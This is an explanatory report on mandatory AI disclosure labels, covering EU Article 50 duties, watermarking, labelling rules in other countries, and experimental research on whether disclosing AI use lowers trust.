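# Do Mandatory AI Disclosure Labels Build Trust or Entrench Stigma?

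## What AI labels are and what the law requires

An AI label is a notice that artificial intelligence made or altered a piece of content, or that the party someone is talking to is a machine. It can be an icon on a photograph, a line under a headline or a spoken sentence at the start of a phone call. The European Union, China, South Korea, India and some US states now require AI disclosure in certain cases, largely on the reasoning that people who know where content comes from are harder to deceive. In many experiments, however, disclosure has lowered people's opinion of the work or of the person who used AI to make it. How much that matters for the laws depends on which uses of AI they cover, which are fewer than the phrase "mandatory labelling" suggests.

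### One video, two kinds of disclosure

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of an AI-generated video in which someone resembling a politician gives a speech to an audience. The Commission, the EU's executive body, classes this as a deepfake, meaning AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles real people, things or events and falsely appears authentic. If a production company makes such a clip with a commercial video generator and posts it on its website, EU law now requires two disclosures. The firm behind the generator has to build in a machine-readable mark, a watermark or metadata that software can detect but a person normally cannot see. The production company has to add a visible label, meaning a disclosure that a person can see or hear, such as an "AI-generated" caption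 on screen when the clip starts.

Anyone can crop out a caption and repost the clip. Metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture, tends to be lost when somebody takes a screenshot. A watermark, a faint pattern hidden in the picture itself, is harder to remove but is no use to a viewer without a detector. The Commission's position is therefore that the production company cannot rely on the generator's hidden mark alone, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without any tool.

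Google works on both sorts of mark. It has its own watermark, SynthID, and supports C2PA, an industry standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a file (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Text is harder to watermark because it has no pixels in which to hide a pattern. Anthropic plans to watermark text from future Claude models by slightly influencing the model's choice of words, so that a detector can estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved in writing a text (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The watermark uses no hidden characters, and readers cannot tell a watermarked passage from an ordinary one. Some critics objected that this must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, replied that quality suffers only in texts shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

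Nearly all experiments on trust test visible labels, because people cannot react to a mark they cannot see. Hidden marks affect readers indirectly, through what platforms decide to display and what a detector may later reveal.

### Article 50 of the AI Act

The EU's rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, the general AI law it adopted in 2024. They divide the obligations between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a newspaper that drafts articles with it is a deployer. A company that builds its own image generator and publishes deepfakes made with it is both.

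| Paragraph | Duty | Who must act | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50(1) | Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(2) | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in machine-readable form, and make them detectable | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| 50(3) | Tell people when emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is running on them | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
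| 50(4) | Disclose deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

Article 50(3) covers software that analyses faces, voices and other bodily data. It has little to do with AI-made content, and the research on labels does not apply to it. An exemption for criminal investigations authorised by law applies throughout the article.

#### Chatbots

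A company that builds a chatbot must design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the interaction. The same rule covers voice assistants, companion apps, social media bots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as booking or buying for someone). An agent that contacts a stranger should disclose that it is artificial and whom it acts for. The rule applies only when people interact with the AI directly. If a customer service worker drafts replies with AI, then checks and sends them herself, the customer does not have to be told.

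The European Commission usually accepts one prominent notice at the start of an interaction, but it expects reminders in riskier settings, such as when people may grow attached to an AI companion or take financial advice from a bot. The system must also disclose that it is AI when a user asks. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a site-wide line such as "Services on this website use AI" or a chat window that introduces its bot as an "assistant" without saying it is AI.

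Providers don't have to tell people they are interacting with an AI when this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission reads this exception narrowly, applying it only when almost no doubt remains. It covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not most customer helpdesk bots or a robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a real animal.

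#### Machine-readable marks

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to mark their output and make it detectable. The Commission treats these as two parts of one duty, so a provider that watermarks everything but gives nobody a way to check for the watermark has not complied. The solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Robust means that detection still works after common alterations and deliberate attacks. This is hard to achieve with a text watermark once somebody has paraphrased the text, so providers will probably have to rely heavily on the feasibility proviso in those cases.

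Standard editing is exempt. The Commission includes spelling and grammar correction, minor cropping, noise removal, transcription and AI translation in this category. A summary needs a mark, as does a photograph in which AI has added or removed a person in a way that changes its meaning. The rule does not cover source code, single words, image captions or messages sent only between machines. A paraphrase needs a mark if it changes style, structure and meaning beyond minor correction, so a draft that a chatbot has tightened may or may not need one.

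#### Deepfakes

Article 50(4) puts the duty on the deployer and requires visible labels instead of marks. The Commission defines "deepfake" more broadly than everyday speech does. The person shown need not exist, as long as they plausibly could, and the definition does not require an intent to deceive. It covers a realistic synthetic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff, and an AI-generated product image that makes the goods look better than they are. It excludes an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, because nobody would believe it was real, and colour correction or other retouching that does not change the viewer's impression.

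The duty is narrower in whom it covers. Someone who posts a deepfake on social media in a personal capacity does not have to label it, because the Act excludes purely personal, non-professional activity, though the provider of the generator must still mark the file. A company that hires an advertising agency and takes no part in deciding how the agency uses AI is not a deployer, and neither is a platform that merely carries the clip. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require it. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures that the very largest platforms may adopt against systemic risks. These gaps are big, because much of the deceptive video that people picture when they hear the word "deepfake" probably comes from private posters, whom the labelling duty does not cover,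 or from people who would ignore it.

Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in films, satire and other evidently artistic, creative or fictional works, but they may do so in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. This lighter rule covers a film with a digitally de-aged actor or a satirical picture of a politician, but not a video of a synthetic influencer trying out a sponsored product. The Commission holds that the ordinary rule applies to works that are both creative and informative, because their informative character prevails.

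#### Text on matters of public interest

Article 50 requires deployers to label AI text only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. The Commission's example is an AI summary, on a newspaper's website, of an article about a town council's decision. The rule does not cover fantasy novels, ordinary product descriptions, professional correspondence, or a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user. Much of the research on AI disclosure studies people who admit to using AI in their own work. Because Article 50 does not require an employee to disclose that they drafted an email with a chatbot, those experiments are more relevant to workplace norms and voluntary disclosure than to this law.

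Even the council summary needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission says someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check or cursory approval is not enough. The exemption lapses if the publisher runs the text through AI again after sign-off and changes its substance. The publisher should also make the identity and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find.

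A newspaper with working editors will therefore seldom have to label its text. It can publish an AI summary without a label if an editor has checked it, but a website that posts the same summary unread must label it. The label that EU law requires on text marks AI writing that no competent person has checked, although readers cannot learn this from the words "AI-generated". Readers who trust such text less may be responding sensibly. Publishers can also label reviewed text voluntarily, and readers cannot easily tell those labels from the compulsory ones.

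The editorial exemption does not remove the provider's duty to mark AI output. The watermark may still be in the published article unless editing has erased it, and a reader with a detector could discover AI use that the newspaper lawfully did not disclose.

#### Dates, fines and enforcement

The only delay is to the marking requirement in Article 50(2). In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reported that the grace period ended that day. A 2025 chatbot that also makes pictures had to identify itself as AI from August but could leave its pictures unmarked until December. The rules are not retroactive, so nobody has to label a deepfake made before 2 August. But text that AI wrote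 in July needs a label if a website published it in September, unless the editorial exemption applies.

Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, so a studio that turns over €2 million a year risks at most €60,000. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national market surveillance authorities will do most of the enforcement. The AI Office, a unit inside the Commission, handles cases where one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, and cases involving AI inside the largest platforms and search engines. This puts most well-known chatbots under its supervision. It can also impose daily penalty payments on a company that disobeys its orders.

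### The Guidelines and the Code of Practice

The examples of the sphinx and the chief executive's avatar come from the Guidelines, which are dated 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the rules began to apply. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. The examples are therefore the regulator's opinion, and a court could reject them. National authorities will presumably still use them as a starting point.

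The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is a voluntary set of commitments that the Commission published on 10 June 2026. One section covers marking by providers, and the other covers visible labelling by deployers, who may use an optional EU icon. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a set of questions and answers, six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments, and the code adds no duties to those in the Act. The Commission and then the AI Board, on which the member states sit, formally approved the code as adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The main practical consequence for providers is that a single mark is not enough. The code sets out a multi-layered approach that includes digitally signed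 metadata, according to a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

The code is voluntary, but signing it changes how a company proves that it has complied with the law. Regulators will mostly check whether a signatory keeps to the code, and they may count that in its favour when they set a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, and the European Commission warns that different national authorities will each judge them individually. The Guidelines suggest that such a company compare its measures with the code's, point by point, and say that it should expect more requests for information. By 18 November 2026 the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories, 103 for the provider section and 219 for the deployer section, so 56 signed both. The providers include Anthropic,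 Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

### China, California and other regimes

China acted earlier and went much further. In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. The measures make the same distinction under other names, with "explicit" labels for people and "implicit" ones in the file's metadata. However, they make the AI service primarily responsible for the visible label, which covers chatbot text as well as synthetic voices, faces and realistic scenes. Users can get a copy without the visible label only if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must then keep a record for at least six months.

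Platforms in China must also check uploads for metadata and add a notice based on what they find. The notice identifies content as AI-generated if the file carries a mark, as possibly AI-generated if there is no mark but the uploader has declared AI use, and as suspected AI-generated if there is neither but the platform detects traces of generation. An uploader who never used AI could presumably get the last notice by mistake, a risk the European rules do not create. Ordinary users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label. The Measures cover private posters, who fall outside Article 50, and contain no general exemption for text that an editor has reviewed.

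California's AI Transparency Act relies mainly on hidden marks. It applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers must embed a "latent" disclosure in the content, let users add a visible one, and offer a free public detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation for each day of non-compliance. An amendment signed in October 2025 moved the start date from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. The amendment also requires large online platforms to detect and display provenance data from January 2027, and extends the law to makers of cameras and other recording devices a year later.

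South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and to label its output, though the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. India's rules for online intermediaries, amended in February 2026, require services that let people create realistic synthetic media to label it prominently and embed metadata. Large social media platforms must also ask uploaders to declare such media. New York's law is the narrowest and covers only advertisements. Since June 2026, anyone who produces or creates an advertisement must conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" they know it contains, meaning an AI-made figure that gives the impression of a human performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

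### Reading the studies

Most of the evidence on how labels affect trust comes from randomised experiments. Researchers might show everyone the same article, for example, but randomly choose who sees it with an AI label. The two groups should on average be alike in everything else (age, politics, dislike of chatbots), so if their ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the label caused the difference. Comparing labelled and unlabelled articles on real websites can't show this, because the AI articles may simply be worse. Many researchers also preregister their studies, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect any data, which makes it much harder to try twenty outcomes and report only the one that worked. To compare studies that use different rating scales, researchers calculate an effect size, d, by dividing the difference between the two groups' averages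 by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. Suppose 200 people give an unlabelled article an average of 5.0 on a seven-point trust scale, 200 others give the labelled copy 4.6, and the standard deviation is 1.25. The label has lowered trust by 0.4 points, and d is 0.4 divided by 1.25, or 0.32. This drop in trust for the same work is the disclosure penalty. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.32, the two groups' ratings overlap heavily. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the unlabelled copy would trust it more than a random reader of the labelled copy about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

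## Why lawmakers want labels, and how to tell whether they work

A disclosure penalty alone doesn't show whether a label has failed. If readers trust an article less once they learn that a chatbot wrote it, the label may have put them off good work, or it may have warned them about bad work, which is partly what legislators wanted.

### What lawmakers hope labels will do

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the reasons for the rules but impose no duties. The European Commission draws on Recitals 132 to 136 of the AI Act, which deal with labelling, to explain the purpose of Article 50. The Commission wants to reduce deception, including impersonation, fraud and manipulation on a large scale. It also wants people to make informed decisions. For example, a caller who learns that a bank's voice is synthetic can ask for a human. With chatbots, the Commission hopes that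 people will avoid relying on them too heavily and will calibrate their trust, which means trusting a chatbot only as much as it deserves. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine might accept the general explanation but look up the dose.

The law is also supposed to help people who never see a particular fake. In the AI Act's *Recital 133*, lawmakers worry that large amounts of synthetic content that is increasingly hard to tell from authentic content will damage trust in information generally. *Recital 136* extends the concern to elections and civic debate.

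These aims can affect trust in opposite ways. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, which introduces the full document, uses "foster trust" and "calibrate their trust" within a few lines of each other. If people currently believe chatbots too readily, calibrating their trust means lowering it. The two phrases are consistent only if labels help people sort information and so lead them to trust the information environment as a whole.

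Another difficulty is that a label describes how something was made, while most of the aims concern whether it will mislead anyone. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, call these process-based and impact-based goals. Digital art made from a text prompt is AI-generated but misleads nobody, while a genuine video cut out of context can mislead badly without any AI. They still see reasons to label the process, because platforms may find it easier to establish how a clip was made than whether it is true, and people who dislike fact-checkers may accept a neutral notice about production.

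EU lawmakers narrowed the gap by requiring visible labels on deepfakes, which by definition falsely appear authentic or truthful, rather than on every AI image. The Commission distinguishes authenticity, which is about whether content is what it purports to be, from truthfulness, which is about whether its claims are correct. If a synthetic avatar of a chief executive reads out the right profit figures, the clip is inauthentic but truthful, and an "AI-generated" caption tells viewers only about its authenticity. *Regulating Authenticity in Artificial Times*, a critique of Article 50, argues that the Act conflates artificiality with inauthenticity and untrustworthiness. That seems too strong a reading of the deepfake definition, but viewers may well conflate them when they see the caption.

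### The right to know

One argument for labels doesn't depend on how they affect trust. "People should know when they are interacting with AI", the Commission writes on its web page, before explaining in the next sentence how knowing will help them. On this view, a company wrongs a lonely customer if it lets her confide for months in an AI companion she believes is human, even if the conversations helped her and the truth would have spoiled them.

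The British philosopher Onora O'Neill gives this view a foundation in her BBC Reith Lectures. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) argues that deceivers do not treat others as moral equals, because they exempt themselves from obligations that they rely on everyone else to keep. She thinks informed consent matters because it shows that nobody deceived or coerced the person who agreed, and that it matters just as much when that person chooses thoughtlessly. This partly answers the objection that readers draw silly conclusions from AI labels, since a patient who refuses an operation for a bad reason was still entitled to hear what the surgeon planned to do.

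O'Neill separates deception from secrecy, and points out that families and doctors keep many things private without betraying anyone. A bot that introduces itself as "Anna from support" deceives the customer, while a novelist who doesn't mention that a chatbot suggested the title has only kept quiet. Her argument therefore supports disclosure where people would otherwise hold a false belief that matters to them, but not disclosure of every use of AI.

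A harder case is a newspaper article drafted by AI and checked by an editor, which Article 50 lets the paper publish without a label. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2025), in *Written input for the AI Office Working Group 2*, object that this is out of line with what readers want. They cite research in which news readers thought it important to know whether AI had written an article, with or without editorial control. But wanting to know doesn't by itself give readers a right to know, and ghostwritten speeches don't usually carry a label either. *Regulating Authenticity in Artificial Times* warns that far-reaching disclosure duties could harm speakers who rely on the anonymity AI gives them to spread a political message.

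People who defend labels on right-to-know grounds still need evidence, but they should look at how many people noticed the label and what they took it to mean, rather than at trust scores. A label doesn't inform people who miss it or who think it means "false".

### Trust and trustworthiness

In the TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill calls the wish for more trust "a stupid aim". She wants more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else. The savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much. Trust is an attitude people hold towards a person or source, while trustworthiness is a quality of that person or source. O'Neill judges trustworthiness by asking whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. She would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school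 minibus.

A fall in trust can mean that a label is working. Suppose a website posts an unchecked AI summary of a drug trial that gives the wrong dose. Readers who see the label, hesitate and look up the dose elsewhere trust the page less and are better off. Now suppose a pharmacist writes an accurate leaflet, tidies the prose with a chatbot and says so. If patients trust the leaflet less by the same amount and ignore it, they are worse off. A researcher who recorded only trust ratings would find the same drop in trust in both cases.

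A single trust score can also hide opposite effects. An employee who admits to using AI may strike colleagues as more honest but less competent. O'Neill says she trusts a shop that takes back socks without asking questions because it has made itself vulnerable to her. Voluntarily admitting that you used AI, when you expect people to think less of you for it, may be similar evidence of honesty. A compulsory label is weaker evidence because the publisher had no choice. So experiments on voluntary admissions may not predict the effects of mandatory labels very well.

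O'Neill also doubts that more information helps people place their trust better. She argues that people judge well when they can trace a claim to a particular source and run some checks on it. The words "AI-generated" give readers little to check, less than a responsible editor's name and contact details would.

### Counting the errors

Researchers who test belief often measure discernment, the gap between people's belief in true content and their belief in false content. It is a useful measure of calibration, but it can miss harm that counting errors would reveal.

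In a hypothetical set of 100 AI-made posts, 80 are accurate and 20 are false. Without labels, readers believe 70% of the accurate posts and 40% of the false ones. They wrongly reject 24 accurate posts and wrongly believe 8 false ones, for a total of 32 errors. One possible label lowers belief in all the posts by 10 percentage points. Another lowers belief only in the false posts, by 20 percentage points.

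| | Accurate posts rejected | False posts believed | Total errors | Discernment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No label | 24 | 8 | 32 | 30 points |
| Label cuts all belief by 10 points | 32 | 6 | 38 | 30 points |
| Label cuts belief in false posts by 20 points | 24 | 4 | 28 | 50 points |

The across-the-board label does not change discernment, but it leads readers to make six more errors. They reject eight more accurate posts and only two more false ones, because accurate posts are four times as common. If 80 of the 100 posts were false, the same label would cut errors from 38 to 32. A label that lowers belief in true and false posts equally reduces errors only if more than half of the posts carrying it are false. It might therefore be useful on a site full of scams and harmful on a decent news site.

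The count treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. If believing a fake cancer cure is more than four times as harmful as doubting a real one, the across-the-board label is worth having even when 80 posts in 100 are accurate.

Wittenberg and colleagues also warn of a possible implied authenticity effect, in which people find unlabelled content more genuine or credible because other content carries a label. Suppose the better label misses 10 of the 20 false posts, and readers believe 50% of those instead of 40% because they see no label. They now believe five of the unlabelled fakes and two of the labelled ones. With the 24 accurate posts they still reject, that makes 31 errors. The label then prevents one error compared with having no labels, instead of four.

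### Do people use disclosures at all?

All of this assumes that labels affect people, but a well-known argument holds that compulsory disclosure mostly doesn't. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) summarizes a 2014 book by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, and quotes its opening suggestion that American lawmakers may rely on compulsory disclosure more than on any other way of regulating, and with less success. *Ben-Shahar & Schneider Symposium Part IX* (Schwarcz, 2024) summarizes their argument that most people have little reason to read disclosures, cannot understand them when they try, and cannot use what they learn to make better decisions.

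Even a good disclosure competes with all the others for people's attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider give the example of mortgages in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, redesigned a confusing form, and the new version did well in laboratory tests. But a borrower taking out a real loan receives at least 50 forms, which can easily exceed a hundred pages in total. They compare attention to common land that each lawmaker uses without considering the effect on the others.

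The complaint about competing disclosures applies to AI labels, though the one about unreadable fine print hardly does, since a label is only a few words or an icon. If labels appear on a large share of posts, people may stop noticing them, as they do with banner advertisements. The mortgage form also suggests that labels could have a much smaller effect in a real feed than in experiments, where participants usually look at one labeled item with nothing else competing for their attention. Even readers who notice "AI-generated" still have to work out what to do about it.

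Ben-Shahar and Schneider would abandon disclosure mandates, but several legal scholars think this goes too far. In *TMI?*, Bubb replies that their critique fits disclosures meant to improve deliberate choices. Other disclosures, such as warning signs, work by intuition and push beliefs or behaviour in a particular direction, so he would test each disclosure instead of presuming against them all. AI labels seem to work at least partly by intuition, which makes them more likely to have an effect but also raises the risk of the across-the-board doubt in the worked example.

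Disclosure can also change the behavior of those who must disclose. Another contributor to The Regulatory Review cites Energy Star, an American label for efficient appliances, and greenhouse gas reporting as schemes that may push companies to improve. Article 50 could do the same for text. A publisher doesn't need the label if a competent person checks the article, so the rule gives publishers a reason to check, and readers would benefit even if they never noticed a label. There is a similar case for machine-readable marks. Ben-Shahar and Schneider say that intermediaries who digest information for consumers don't need disclosure mandates, but platforms trying to spot AI content do need help, since detection software gives only probabilities and can miss new kinds of fakes.

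The law professor Lauren Willis accepts that disclosure fails but blames weak regulation. In The Regulatory Review's *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* (2015), she describes disclosure as a fig leaf that lets firms escape responsibility for what they have disclosed. The AI Act avoids the worst of this because recital 136 provides that a label should not influence the decision on whether content is illegal, so a caption does not make a defamatory deepfake lawful. Willis also thinks people like having disclosures they never read, because the existence of one reassures them. If she is right, polls in which large majorities favour AI labels are weak evidence that the labels help anybody.

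None of this fully answers the argument that people have a right to know. *Disclosure as Distribution*, a reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's earlier work, points out that they rest their case on costs and benefits. Someone who thinks people are entitled to the truth could accept their evidence about bad decisions and still want labels, as long as people read them.

### Building trust, calibrating it or entrenching stigma

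AI stigma is a lasting negative judgment of AI use itself, whatever the quality or truth of the work. A disclosure penalty may be a sign of stigma, but finding one in a single experiment doesn't establish it.

Labels build trust if people trust a work, or the person or outlet behind it, more with the disclosure than without it. A weaker result is that disclosure lowers trust, but by less than the exposure penalty, which is the drop in trust when someone else reveals undisclosed AI use. That would give people a reason to disclose, although trust would still be lower than if nobody had found out about the AI use. Higher trust is also not a benefit if the work is bad, and a label that made readers more confident in false posts would do harm.

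Only studies that include both good and bad work can show whether labels improve calibration. If labels work, readers should get better at telling true from false, or make fewer errors in a realistic mix of the two. They should also respond to relevant facts, for example by marking down an unchecked AI summary more than one a specialist has verified. An experiment that uses only one accurate article can show that a label lowers trust in it, which is a drawback, but not whether the label would have protected readers from an inaccurate one.

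Stigma would appear as a similar penalty on labeled work whether it is true or false, good or poor. But readers who can't check an article may also penalize it because they reasonably guess that AI articles are worse on average. The evidence for stigma is stronger if the penalty remains after readers have proof that the work is good, or if it extends to things the same person made without AI. For labels to entrench stigma, the penalty must last, which a single session can't show, and the labels must help sustain it. People may dislike AI work whether or not a law exists, so the useful comparison is between places or periods with and without mandatory labels, as researchers have done for genetically modified food.

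Behaviour should count for more than survey answers. O'Neill observes that people tell pollsters they distrust institutions but keep relying on them when they have alternatives. Someone who gives a labelled article a lower score but still reads it has lost less trust than the score implies, and someone who cancels a subscription has probably lost more than a point on a seven-point scale.

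## Experiments in which people admit to using AI

Researchers who write that honesty about AI backfires usually cite *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025). It reports thirteen experiments in which participants judged a person or an investment fund that either did or didn't admit to using AI for a piece of work. The people judged were supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts and creative workers. Participants consistently placed less trust in those that admitted it.

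The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes experiments with more than 5,000 people. Average trust was 16% lower for a professor who disclosed using AI to grade, 18% lower for investment firms that disclosed using AI and 20% lower for graphic designers who did. These are differences in average ratings, so the 16% drop doesn't mean that 16% of students stopped trusting the professor. Nearly all of them may have rated the professor slightly lower.

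### A professor and a warehouse director

In the grading scenario, some participants read that the professor had used AI, some read that a human teaching assistant had helped, and some read nothing about either, according to Glessmer's (2025) notes on the paper. The assistant is a useful comparison because in both cases the professor delegated some of the grading. Participants had less trust in the professor who had used AI than in the one who had an assistant's help, which suggests that they didn't object only to the delegation.

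In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 paper in *Social Psychology Quarterly*, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse. Participants read a short job description and then a notice in which the managing director dismissed one of their coworkers. One randomly chosen group saw that the director had drafted the notice with ChatGPT, while the other saw a spinning loading wheel and no mention of AI. Everyone then answered four questions about trust, such as whether they would be comfortable giving the director a critical task they couldn't monitor.

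Average trust was 2.81 in the group that saw the loading wheel and 2.38 in the group that learned about ChatGPT, a drop of 15%. The effect size (d) is 0.46, so a random member of the first group would trust the director more than a random member of the second about 63% of the time. The estimate is very imprecise because the experiment had only 94 participants, and the data are compatible with an effect close to zero or as large as 0.9. Schilke and Reimann repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. The thirteen earlier experiments make it hard to doubt that people penalise disclosure in scenarios like these, but the size of the penalty in any one scenario is much less certain.

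### Why admitting it costs trust

Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust by legitimacy, the judgment that a way of working is proper and fits shared norms. People expect a manager to write a dismissal notice personally. When he admits to using AI, they see someone who ignores the usual rules and become wary of depending on him. Three of the thirteen experiments in *The transparency dilemma* tested this idea with different designs.

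The 2026 paper divides legitimacy into three parts, following the sociologist Mark Suchman. Cognitive legitimacy is whether a practice seems normal, which Schilke and Reimann measure as typicality. Pragmatic legitimacy is whether the person is useful to others and does the job properly, measured as commitment. Moral legitimacy is whether the person is sincerely doing the right thing, measured as authenticity. Schilke and Reimann think people judge typicality first. An unusual practice quickly alarms people, and only then do they consider whether the person is committed and sincere.

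The researchers first asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had disclosed using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Of these, 76 had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate, and they explained them under each of the three headings. One complained that the manager was "taking the easy route". ChatGPT then scored every answer for each theme on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers checked its work. Typicality scored highest under the cognitive heading (5.63), commitment under the pragmatic one (6.80) and authenticity under the moral one (7.89). This is weak support for the scheme, because the questions supplied the definitions. If you ask people how someone's conduct falls short of being right and sincere, many will write about sincerity. The 54 people who had no concerns may be more interesting, but the researchers didn't question them further.

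The warehouse experiment is a better test. Before rating their trust in the director, participants rated how typical his working practices were, how authentic he was and how committed he was to his job. Those who knew he had used ChatGPT gave lower ratings on all three, and these statistically accounted for the drop in trust.

But Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that their experiment can't show that one of these three perceptions causes another, because they measured the perceptions and didn't manipulate them. When they analysed all three together, typicality had almost no separate connection with trust, which they take as a sign that it works through the other two. The result would look much the same if typicality had no effect and people who disliked the director rated him low on everything. Participants also had to think about the director's commitment and sincerity just before they rated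 trust, which may have made both matter more.

Participants might have given the director some credit for honesty. In a separate analysis, lower perceived commitment accounted for a 0.63-point drop in trust, more than the total drop of 0.43. This implies that among participants who thought the director equally committed, those who knew he had used ChatGPT would trust him about 0.2 points more on average. In a sample this small, that difference could easily be noise.

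If the legitimacy explanation is right, the penalty for disclosing AI use should shrink as norms change, whereas a penalty based on a guess that a letter from ChatGPT took less care should last as long as the guess seems sound. Schilke and Reimann left competence out of their main model because AI could make someone look more or less capable. In the replication, they measured ability, benevolence and integrity, and found these distinct from the three parts of legitimacy. They think doubts about legitimacy come first and lead to doubts about the person's qualities. That is plausible, but none of the experiments varied how good the letter was, so the results don't show whether the distrust is a prejudice or a sensible guess.

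### Softer wording, compulsion and exposure

Article 50 wouldn't require the professor or the warehouse director to disclose that they used AI. The experiments are relevant to mandatory labels mainly because the last five studies in *The transparency dilemma* vary how the audience finds out.

Changing the wording didn't remove the penalty. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, tested different wordings with nearly 1,000 American office workers in *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*. Participants were 8 percentage points more likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if the colleague described using AI to help the team rather than for personal efficiency. Both still did much worse than a colleague who didn't mention AI. In news, more detail may even hurt. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with 40 people, only detailed disclosures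 lowered trust.

Schilke and Reimann also found the penalty whether or not participants already knew that AI was involved, so surprise can't be the whole explanation. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgment to a machine's even when the machine does better, can't fully explain it either. Glessmer notes that participants trusted a person who used AI less than they trusted an AI working alone. They seem to have blamed the person for handing over the job, and disliked that more than the machine itself.

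The comparison most relevant to lawmakers is between voluntary and compulsory disclosure. People who disclosed using AI faced a penalty whether they volunteered the information or a rule required it, so making disclosure mandatory wouldn't remove the penalty, at least in a scenario of this kind. The two penalties may still differ in size. More importantly, participants judged one person's required disclosure without experiencing a rule that applied to everyone. If all the professors in a university had to report using AI for grading, students would have trouble singling out one of them as atypical, so the legitimacy theory predicts a smaller penalty.

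Schilke and Reimann (2026) didn't test disclosure policies, but they say a mandate needs strong enforcement because otherwise people who comply are trusted less while those who conceal their AI use aren't. They also suggest pairing the mandate with a campaign that presents AI use as typical. Such a campaign would probably help the professor, but it fits poorly with EU rules on unchecked AI text, which are partly meant to make readers a little more careful.

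Participants' trust still fell further when a third party exposed someone's AI use than when the person disclosed it. In *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less*, an article on the University of Arizona's website, Schilke and Reimann describe the choice as one between a backlash now and the risk of a worse one later. Long et al., in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found something similar with public health messages: disclosing AI use preserved the institution's credibility, while revealing it afterward substantially damaged the source's trustworthiness. They also found that audiences didn't suspect AI in professional-quality messages that didn't mention it, which helps explain why people might risk concealing it.

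### Lazier and less competent

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments, with about 4,400 people, on how observers judge workers who use AI. The experiments draw on attribution theory, which is about how people explain one another's behaviour. If a worker produces a good report without help, observers credit skill and effort. AI makes both less necessary, so observers can't tell how much credit the worker deserves. An earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), suggests that they assume the worst about the worker's skill and effort.

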